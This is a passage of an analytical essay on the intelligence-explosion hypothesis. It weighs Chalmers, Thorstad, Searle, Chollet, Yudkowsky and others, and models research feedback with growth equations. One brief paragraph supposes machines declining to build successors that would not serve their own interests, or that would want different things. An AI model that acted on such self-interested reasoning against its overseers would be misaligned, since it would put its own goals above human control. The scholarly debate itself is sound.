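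Good's conclusion depends heavily on this thesis. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the machines pass 100 times the starting level after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. There is then no explosion, even though every machine is still better than its designer, as Good's reasoning requires.

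Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also admits that the result depends on how one measures intelligence. An argument that succeeds on one scale will almost certainly fail on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he asks for a measure that fits the ordinary idea of intelligence.

Chalmers has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It assumes that some ability G, such as programming, amplifies itself, because better programmers can build systems that program better still. It also assumes that a large enough gain in G always brings some gain in another ability H, such as scientific reasoning. Then, absent defeaters, both will explode. The argument leaves open which abilities would explode. Chalmers finds an explosion in science more plausible than one in happiness.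 But a system good at design may be able to create happy systems without being happy itself.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers argues that an explosion requires an ability that amplifies itself, a correlation between that ability and others that matter, and systems that use the abilities they have. He sorts the obstacles into three corresponding kinds: structural, correlation and manifestation.

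| Obstacle | How it would prevent an explosion | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: limits | Humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence | It would be surprising if evolution had just reached the top |
| Structural: no takeoff | Humans cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves | People can probably emulate brains and then improve on them |
| Structural: diminishing returns | Each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one | Small differences between designers lead to large differences in what they design |
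| Correlation | The ability that explodes has little effect on others that people care about | Good designers could still build systems that have those other abilities |
| Manifestation: circumstances | A disaster or a shortage of resources stops the process | Disasters are possible, but energy should last for many generations of machines |
| Manifestation: motives | People or machines choose not to build successors, or stop others from doing so | This is the likeliest obstacle, but prevention may not work indefinitely |

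Chalmers's answer on diminishing returns matters most, because he considers them perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He compares Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks the difference in their ability to design things is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

Chalmers reports a discussion with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, who agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Machines themselves might be reluctant to build successors, either because people had designed them that way or because they saw that successors would not serve their interests. Good's proposal that a selfish machine should improve itself would address some of this reluctance, but not that of a machine that suspects its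 improved version would want different things.

### The commentators of 2012

Several commentators in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* questioned the equivalence premise. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate and evolution too complex to repeat. Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries for this. He roughly estimated that simulating cells and their connections would take until about 2100, the remaining details of the brain another century, and the body and its surroundings one more century after that.

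Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a subtler problem with the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolves extremely rarely, anyone who asks about it will live where it did evolve, so people cannot conclude from their own existence that it evolves easily. They noted that octopus intelligence is better evidence because it arose separately. Chalmers largely agreed and gave the argument from evolution a secondary role. These doubts matter less now that AI has advanced through machine learning, without emulating a brain or rerunning evolution.

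The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the amplification premise. He objected that a series of increases reaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers answered that he had defined the series so that every increase was at least a fixed amount, δ. This keeps the argument valid, but McDermott can still doubt that any such series will exist. McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs only a small extension, to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would then find new methods.

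The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create a machine that computes more than they can. Chalmers saw no reason why superintelligence would need such a machine. If human thought is computable, mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class of computing systems, and that class may also include systems far more intelligent than Einstein.

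Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, predicted a defeater without disputing the premises. He argued that if superintelligence is likely, people probably already live in a simulation created by superintelligent beings, who would destroy humanity before it became a threat. Chalmers thought these beings would more probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards, in which case the unwatched simulations would pose little danger to them.

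Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might largely determine whether his arguments succeeded. The best challenge to it in his reply came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who applied Good's reasoning to teaching. If people taught someone to surpass all existing teachers, this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, since teaching teachers is part of teaching. There would then "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the brain's capacity may limit what any teacher can achieve. The cases differ because designers of AI can change the machine's capacity as well as what it learns, but the parody does show that Good's wording cannot establish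 an explosion by itself.

Chalmers also argued that even if algorithms were already close to their limits, machines could still become faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses had done in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He thought such a being would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs, even if not as far as humans are above mice.

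### Digital minds and Hanson's objection

Muehlhauser and Salamon develop this last idea in the book that Eden and colleagues edited. They point out that a digital mind could use far more hardware than fits inside a skull, send signals faster than nerves do, copy itself and edit its own code. These advantages support the amplification premise without requiring proportionality. Once one machine can do the work of a leading AI researcher, its owners can expand the research workforce by running as many copies as they have computers for, even if no copy is cleverer than the first. Whether the extra copies would speed up research in proportion depends on what else the research needs.

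Hanson's printed comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter leaves the argument's premises largely unchallenged but disputes that their worry is specific to AI. They fear machines that are far more capable than humans and do not share human values. Hanson replies that faster change always increases conflict between generations. Human capacity has grown at an increasing rate, with big jumps at the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and values have changed faster whenever capacity did. Older generations therefore spend more of their lives alongside younger and more powerful people whose values they dislike. It matters little to him whether those descendants are machines, or whether their power comes from intelligence.

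His commentary on Chalmers's paper was deflationary in a different way. He considered the conclusion too weak to be significant, because intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade, and culture develops as well. Chalmers calculated that three points per decade would add 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to AI+ level but nowhere near AI++. Chalmers saw no reason to expect cultural development to close the rest of the gap within centuries. Chalmers has the stronger argument on timing, since a change that takes decades would leave people far less time to adapt than one that takes many thousands of years.

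### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts the growth that is supposed to follow, a question the commentators of 2012 had mostly left alone. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* argues that an explosion is probable, set the minimum for one at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, a thousandfold gain takes 73 generations, and that rate must hold throughout.

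Thorstad begins by arguing that sustained growth on this scale is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often subsides. A well-known 1960 model, for example, extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity by 2026. This argument raises the standard of evidence for Chalmers's amplification premise, especially in versions that expect an explosion within months or days, but it does not count against any single premise.

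Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first, much as the easiest fish are caught first in a pond that is never restocked. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same decline, because it is caused by the problems and not the researchers. This is a direct objection to the proportionality thesis.

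Diminishing returns would slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent it. While research effort on chips rose eighteenfold, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, increasing more than a millionfold. A workforce of machines that grew as fast as computing power would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the research. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows compared with the difficulty.

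Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. New hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. The arithmetic is correct for a fixed algorithm, but a better designer might find one without the slow part. The need for factories is harder to get around, and it threatens Chalmers's fallback as well as his proportionality thesis, because faster and more numerous machines need more chips.

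Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet physical or resource limits sooner or later. Some transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. In Chalmers's scheme, these are partly limits on possible intelligence and partly shortages of resources. He thinks the physical limits probably lie far above the human level. Knowing how small transistors can be is not enough to work out how intelligent a machine made of them could become.

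Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If this pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

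But the result depends on the scale, as Chalmers had warned. Chess and Go players are ranked by Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of about ten to one. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a steady rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and they could offer this one. It would do little to support their case, because odds at chess have no obvious connection with the ability to design AI, but neither do Thorstad's linear measures.

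### Whether Chalmers and Bostrom support the growth they need

Thorstad then asks whether the two best-known philosophical defences overcome his doubts. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis only with the example of Turing. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

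Chalmers's version with a self-amplifying ability G seems to avoid this second problem, because it can start from design ability alone. Thorstad replies that the example then fails in other ways, because Turing's machines may have had no design ability, and Turing's achievement suggests that he was far better at design than an average person. These criticisms succeed, because the example shows only that a better designer can make something very important, and the proportionality thesis requires much more than that.

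Bostrom's defence, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), rests on a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed to add a unit of intelligence. An explosion follows if optimization power is high while recalcitrance stays low. Thorstad examines five reasons Bostrom gives for expecting low recalcitrance. Three are that engineers could quickly improve the first emulated brain, train a system on more material, such as the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds all of this plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would continue as far as superintelligence. The other two possibilities are that one clever insight into software is enough, or that a system takes off once its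 general reasoning becomes good enough to improve itself. Thorstad thinks these two merely restate the hope of an explosion.

Bostrom's fastest kind of growth requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. He derives this fall from an imagined case in which a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he considers broadly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, and that more transistors do not mean proportionately more intelligence. He is right that the hardware record does not support falling recalcitrance, but that record does not settle how hard it is to improve software, which Bostrom included in his 18-month figure.

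Chalmers can defend his conclusion with much slower growth than Bostrom's. Thorstad calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty. He regards exponential growth as often too slow for an explosion, but a thousandfold increase in twenty years would fit comfortably within the decades that Chalmers allows for the amplification premise. But that growth requires ten doublings in a row, and Chalmers has no evidence that returns would hold up for that long.

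In a 2022 working paper with the same title, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". The abstract of the published article calls them "undersupported", which fits his evidence better. Drugs, crops and transistors show that returns to research often fall, but in those cases humans did the research and the products did not become researchers.

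## Objections to machine minds and to intelligence as a single quantity

Thorstad granted that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but other critics grant neither. Some argue that machines cannot think or understand. Others argue that machines cannot match human performance, whatever goes on inside them, or that there is no single quantity called intelligence for them to increase. People often treat these claims as one, but a machine that understood nothing could still design a better machine.

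### Searle's Chess Room

The philosopher John Searle attacked Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in "I Married a Computer", a 1999 review in The New York Review of Books that became his chapter in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but denied that this would give them minds.

Searle's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions per second, scored the final ones on about 8,000 factors and chose the move that led to the highest score. Searle imagines a man who does not know chess, alone in a locked room. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a board. He looks them up in a rule book and passes back other symbols. With a good enough rule book he wins, but he still doesn't understand chess.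 Searle concludes that no computer understands chess merely by running a program. He made the same argument in 1980 with a man who answers questions in written Chinese without knowing the language.

Searle also accuses Kurzweil of confusing simulating a process with duplicating it. A perfect computer model of a stomach cannot digest a pizza, and in his view a computer model of a brain is likewise not conscious. The argument also applies to neural networks, because an ordinary symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that they can. Searle calls the brain a machine and sees no objection in principle to an artificial one made of other materials, provided it has the brain's power to cause consciousness.

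In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil replied that the man is only the central processor of a larger system. He argued that the understanding lies in the whole pattern of the program and the man's billions of notes, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. He added that he meant "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain, comparable to an artificial stomach that really digests. Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" is ambiguous, because a pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him in producing answers but not in producing the conscious thoughts that go with them. He also insisted that if the man cannot get from the symbols to their meanings, neither can the whole computer.

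This last step assumes what Kurzweil disputes, since a whole can have properties its parts lack. But Kurzweil does not show that the whole system understands anything, and he concedes that subjective experience cannot be measured objectively.

An intelligence explosion does not depend on whether Searle or Kurzweil is right about machine understanding. Searle separates two senses of "intelligence". In the psychological sense, he is more intelligent than his dog, and a calculator has no intelligence. In the other sense, which he calls observer-relative, a machine is more intelligent than a person if it produces better results. Good's loop requires only better results. A program that finds a better way to train AI has improved its successor, whether or not it has any experience of doing so. Kurzweil thinks that a competent questioner would soon expose a machine that didn't understand language,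 which would mean that machines that perform well enough do understand it. If Searle is right, they perform just as well without understanding. Consciousness matters far more to Kurzweil's hope that people will live on as software than to an intelligence explosion.

### Whether machines can match human performance

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello doubt the performance itself. Their chapter in the volume that Eden and colleagues edited, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", argues that believers rely on faith. By "the singularity" they mean the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than humans. The argument runs:

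1. People who believe in a momentous, unseen and distant event do so as rationalists, empiricists or fideists.
2. A rationalist must have a valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable.
3. An empiricist must have direct perception of the event or beings in question.
4. The singularity is such an event, and nobody has perceived it.
5. The main argument for it, which is Chalmers's, is valid, but its premises are not probable.
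6. So people who believe in the singularity are fideists, who believe with little or no evidence.

Most of the argument concerns the fifth step, especially Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. If human minds can compute things that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can, and if AI and the process of building it stay within the limits of Turing machines, then AI will never reach the human level. These assumptions are consistent with one another, so Chalmers's premise is not certain. Bringsjord and his co-authors add that nobody has refuted such a view of the mind beyond reasonable doubt, so the premise is not beyond reasonable doubt either.

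They also saw no progress that would make the premise evident. In 2012, they wrote that a sharp toddler was still better at language than any machine. They also wrote that no machine could write a program to compute an arbitrary function from its mathematical definition, even for the simple functions assigned in introductory programming classes.

Bringsjord and his co-authors argue that the premises are not even probable. They cite the slow progress of AI since Aristotle's work on logic, but admit that this "isn't much of an argument". Their more principled argument is that anyone who expects machines above the human level should be able to say what the difference would consist in, and they searched the literature without finding an answer. They don't count speed alone as such a difference, so they would not be impressed by aliens who played perfect chess by running a known algorithm on very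 fast hardware.

Vinge replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. People who plan for an uncertain technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. His example of the difference was a machine that passes the Turing test and then runs much faster. He welcomed the programming task as a milestone and thought the computers of 2012 could probably do it about as well as people.

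In a second printed reply, Michael Anissimov disputed the idea that minds can do more than Turing machines. He wrote that cognitive scientists generally treat intelligence as a collection of algorithms, and that by the Church-Turing thesis a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. He suspected that the opposing view came from a belief in human exceptionalism, like the old belief that humans are separate from the animal kingdom.

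The Church-Turing thesis covers only algorithms, so Anissimov's conclusion depends on the view that the mind consists of algorithms, which he admits not everyone accepts. But the objection about Turing machines is weak even if that view is wrong. Limits on what Turing machines can compute apply to infinite classes of problems. A person meets only a finite number of problems in a lifetime, and for any finite list, some program gives all the right answers. Whether engineers can find programs that do as well as people is a practical question, and there is far more evidence about it now than in 2012.

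In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Their score was at silver-medal level. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the machines did not do all the work themselves. Progress in programming is closer to the test that Bringsjord and his co-authors proposed. Chen, Wang and Qu note in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have discovered algorithms that feed back into AI development. By May 2026, Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was reportedly writing over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted.

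Machines are therefore no longer behind novices at programming or formal problem solving. The Olympiad proofs also suggest how a machine could differ from humans by more than speed. Checking every possible string of symbols in order of length would eventually find any such proof, but it would be hopelessly slow on any hardware. AlphaProof had learned from practice which steps were worth trying, whereas the chess-playing aliens only run their procedure faster. A machine above the human level might choose steps better than any person. These results don't prove that the mind is a Turing machine, or that AI can match people at everything, since mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers.

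### Whether there is a general intelligence to increase

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras deep-learning software, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that the idea of an intelligence explosion misunderstands intelligence. He holds that no intelligence is general. Each species' intelligence is specialized for its own way of life, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture. He thinks the environment now limits human intelligence more than the brain does, in which case a better brain alone would achieve little.

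Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this average includes worlds with no patterns, where learning is useless, and that we do not live in such a world.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with methods for predicting a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It works perfectly for a coin with exactly that bias and badly for most others. Another method, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from M heads and N tails:

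P(next is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 151/227, or about 0.67, that the next toss will be heads. Given enough tosses, the rule works for a coin of any fixed bias. But if the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate only settles near one third, while a person soon predicts each toss almost with certainty. In a world with patterns, then, some methods are more general than others, even though none is best in every conceivable world. Yudkowsky thinks humans are more general than octopuses in the same way, and that this is why people have been able to work on the Moon.

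His reply defeats the argument from the theorem but does not establish a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes the "linear model", which ranks all intelligent beings from less to more intelligent, and notes that predictions of an explosion sometimes rely on it. A very capable AI may fail at tasks that look obvious to people, so such failures do not prove that it lacks general intelligence. Nor does a high score on an IQ test prove that it has broad abilities. This is a problem for talk of machines a thousand times as intelligent as humans. It is less of a problem for Chalmers's version with a self-amplifying ability, since the ability to improve AI could grow rapidly even if there is no common scale for other abilities.

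As evidence that intelligence depends on culture, Chollet cites feral children, who grow up without human company and never acquire normal language. Yudkowsky replies that evolution had no reason to build into the brain what childhood among other people always supplied, so the human brain's dependence on culture doesn't show that every mind needs it. His counterexample is Go. Human masters learn from centuries of recorded games and from other masters, and the program AlphaGo started from a database of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and reached a far superhuman level after three days of playing against itself.

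Go has fixed rules, however, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for the outside world. The example shows that a machine can do without one body of human culture, but not that it can replace slow experiments. Culture may also be less of an obstacle than Chollet suggests, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

In the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but doesn't expect it to explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky's criticisms of the rest of Chollet's argument don't refute this objection, since it depends on how much the other parts of the system slow improvement, not on whether intelligence is general.

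### What the "self" in self-improvement is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. He attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on problems whose answers a computer can check. He argues that this progress doesn't show that AI is getting better at the other tasks self-improvement would require. He compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns to noise. AI agents are typically many copies of one trained model, so without more varied input they converge on the same tasks. This is a good objection to the idea that research capacity would grow in proportion to the number of copies, because a thousand copies of one researcher may have much the same ideas.

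Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents set up the technical framework, but they ignored feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed. The experiment covered only that summer's models, but it tested open-ended judgement, which a computer-checked proof does not.

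Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and asked what each method improves and who checks the improvement. A system may improve its answers, its training, the evaluator that judges its work, or the research process. Nearly all the papers describe improvement against a fixed standard, with people auditing the results. Systems that also rewrite their own standard of "better", with nobody checking, are rare. Demonstrated gains are strongest where a formal verifier checks the work and weakest where a model only assesses itself.

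Good's argument does not require a machine to literally improve itself, because the machine can design a separate successor. But Salvaggio's question matters for measurement, since testing for self-sustaining acceleration requires deciding first which inputs count as outside. If the "self" is one model, the engineers, chips and data that go into the next model are all outside help, but if it is an AI company, the engineers are part of it.

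### The singularity as a religious idea

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, also writing in Eden and colleagues' volume, calls the promise of immortality as software "techno-supernaturalism". She finds close parallels with religion in the writings of Kurzweil, Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. In these writings, a program replaces the soul and simulation by future machines replaces resurrection. Bostrom describes a posthuman bliss beyond human imagination, much as the medieval rabbi Maimonides described the bliss of the world to come. Kurzweil expects the universe to "wake up" and become conscious, which is as close to God as he can imagine.

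Proudfoot suggests that fear of death explains the appeal. According to terror management theory in psychology, awareness of death causes a potentially crippling terror, which people relieve by believing in immortality and in powerful protectors. In his printed comment, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agrees about the parallels but thinks this explanation may be unnecessary, because belief in an afterlife is so widespread that even an atheist may absorb it and recast it in scientific terms. He also thinks Proudfoot spends too much effort on logical puzzles about identity and too little on the body. Like Chollet, he holds that a mind has to interact with its surroundings.

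In a footnote, Proudfoot says that her explanation does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies religion. Superintelligent machines may arrive even if people believe in them because they are afraid to die. But a motive can make someone's belief worthless as evidence, if that person would have believed the same thing whatever the facts were. Proudfoot's charge applies much better to Kurzweil's account than to Yudkowsky's, since a longing for immortality hardly explains a fear that machines will use up what humans need to survive. Sceptics can have motives too, as Anissimov's remark about human exceptionalism implies.

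More recent critics focus instead on money and power. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that belief in existential risk from an intelligence explosion is mainly an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He also argued that no AI system had ever shown sustained self-improvement, a claim people can test regardless of anyone's motives. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR, which evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how much AI had sped up the company's progress. Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Outsiders cannot check that evidence, so they have good reason to ask about motives. Motives would not matter for a computer-checked proof, because outsiders could run the checker themselves.

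## The mathematics of the feedback loop

Whether Good's loop explodes depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. Chalmers was disappointed that his commentators did not address this question. A year after Chalmers replied to them, Yudkowsky (2013) devoted a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, to it. He studied the returns on what he called cognitive reinvestment, in which an AI uses its thinking to get better algorithms, faster chips or more computers, which then let it do more thinking.

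### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky starts with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi ran at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The key number is k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Fermi's pile reached k = 1.0006, just past the critical point of 1. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and the reaction ran for 28 minutes before Fermi shut it down.

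The growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, when the products of earlier fissions break down. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both k and how long each round takes, and the same is true of machines that design machines.

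Yudkowsky did not intend this as an argument from analogy. He uses k to sort opinions about AI into three groups. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. An AI that puts work w into improving itself gains only log(w), because the easy improvements soon run out. If w is 1,000, the gain is 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises it to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, where intelligent people reinvest what they earn and discover, and growth has been roughly exponential for decades. AI would gradually raise the growth rate. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. His own view is the "intelligence explosion", where k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, because an AI can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories. He expected a self-improving system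 either to stall without outside help or to start growing very fast, with little in between. AI companies in 2026 are somewhere in between, since their systems speed up research while people still direct it and buy more chips.

### Evidence from evolution and chess

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the evolution of the human brain, which he also used against Plebe and Perconti. By his rough dates, natural selection took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million more to reach modern humans, so later gains do not seem to have been harder.

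The human brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though it uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. When a better arrangement of neurons allowed the same thinking with less tissue, natural selection could have saved energy by shrinking the brain. Yudkowsky concludes from this growth that better "algorithms" in the brain made additional tissue more worthwhile.

He supports this with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. For an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 768 generations. For an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations. If successive improvements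 had brought ever smaller advantages, the brain's evolution would have almost stopped.

This argument has weak points, several of which Yudkowsky raises himself. Years are a poor measure of how much selection took place. Once early humans competed mainly by intelligence, selection probably acted on their brains much more strongly, so the later, shorter period may have involved more selection than the earlier one. Fitness is also a poor measure of intelligence, because if everyone prefers the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in offspring.

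Much of the human lead over chimpanzees may also come from language and writing, which let knowledge accumulate across generations. Acquiring them could be a threshold that a species crosses only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely past it, since people cannot copy skills directly to one another as machines could. He may be right, but the fossil record cannot confirm it.

Chess offers more direct evidence about software. Deep Blue had an Elo rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, not counting the special-purpose chess chips that did most of its searching. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor running at 2.4 billion. A 500-point lead means expected odds of about 18 to 1. Chess programs clearly had a lot of room for better algorithms. But human programmers, rather than the chess programs themselves, found those algorithms,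 so the example does not measure the return on reinvestment.

Yudkowsky lists other records, some of which rise exponentially while others hardly rise at all. He argues for working out what causes progress in each case rather than picking one as the model for AI. He had once asked Kurzweil why Kurzweil's chart continued the same trend in computing after machines had far surpassed the human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards, because engineers produce the trend. Faster engineers should therefore produce a faster trend, unless chips happen to become harder to improve at exactly the same rate.

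### The growth equation

Most later writers put the loop into one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r.

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is some measure of what AI can do, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the pace and is unrelated to Fermi's k. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and A goes to infinity in finite time.

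With k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, the solutions for three values of r are:

r = 0.8: A = (1 + 0.2t)^5

r = 1: A = e^t

r = 1.2: A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the three differ by too little for most measures of AI to detect reliably. After four years, the last is more than 160 times the first. Small errors in r therefore lead to large errors in later values, and early data are a poor guide to r.

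### Where the exponent comes from

The usual way to get r is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the researchers doubles the output of ideas if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, so any positive β makes growth slower than exponential.

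Progress has stayed exponential because the number of human researchers has grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across the industries, products and firms it examines, research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Thorstad uses its best-known example, the eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law, to argue against an intelligence explosion.

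In Jones's model, steady growth requires λ times the growth rate of research effort, L, to equal β times the growth rate of technology, A. If A is measured by the number of transistors on a chip, it doubled about 21 times while L doubled about four times, so λ is roughly five times β for chips.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of capability, and let C be the computing power available for research. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

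dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With C held fixed, r is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. An explosion can therefore happen even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as the growing workforce more than makes up for it. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2, as in the last column of the table; swapping the two values gives 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues put the condition in terms of elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. They add the direct effect of existing ideas on new ones, 1 − β in Jones's model, to the effect that runs through AI's capabilities, which is the product of two elasticities. Suppose one per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by 0.8 per cent, and one per cent more capability raises the output of new ideas by 0.4 per cent. The product is 0.32. If β is 0.4, the total is 0.6 + 0.32 =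 0.92, and growth slows. If one per cent more capability instead raised the output of new ideas by 0.6 per cent, the total would be 1.08, enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

λ may not be the same for machines as for people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a hundredfold increase in research effort over a year counts as a speed-up of only about thirtyfold, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74. Part of the loss comes from recruiting less able people as a field expands. Copies of an AI are all equally able, so their λ could be closer to 1. But Salvaggio's objection that copies tend to converge on the same tasks points the other way.

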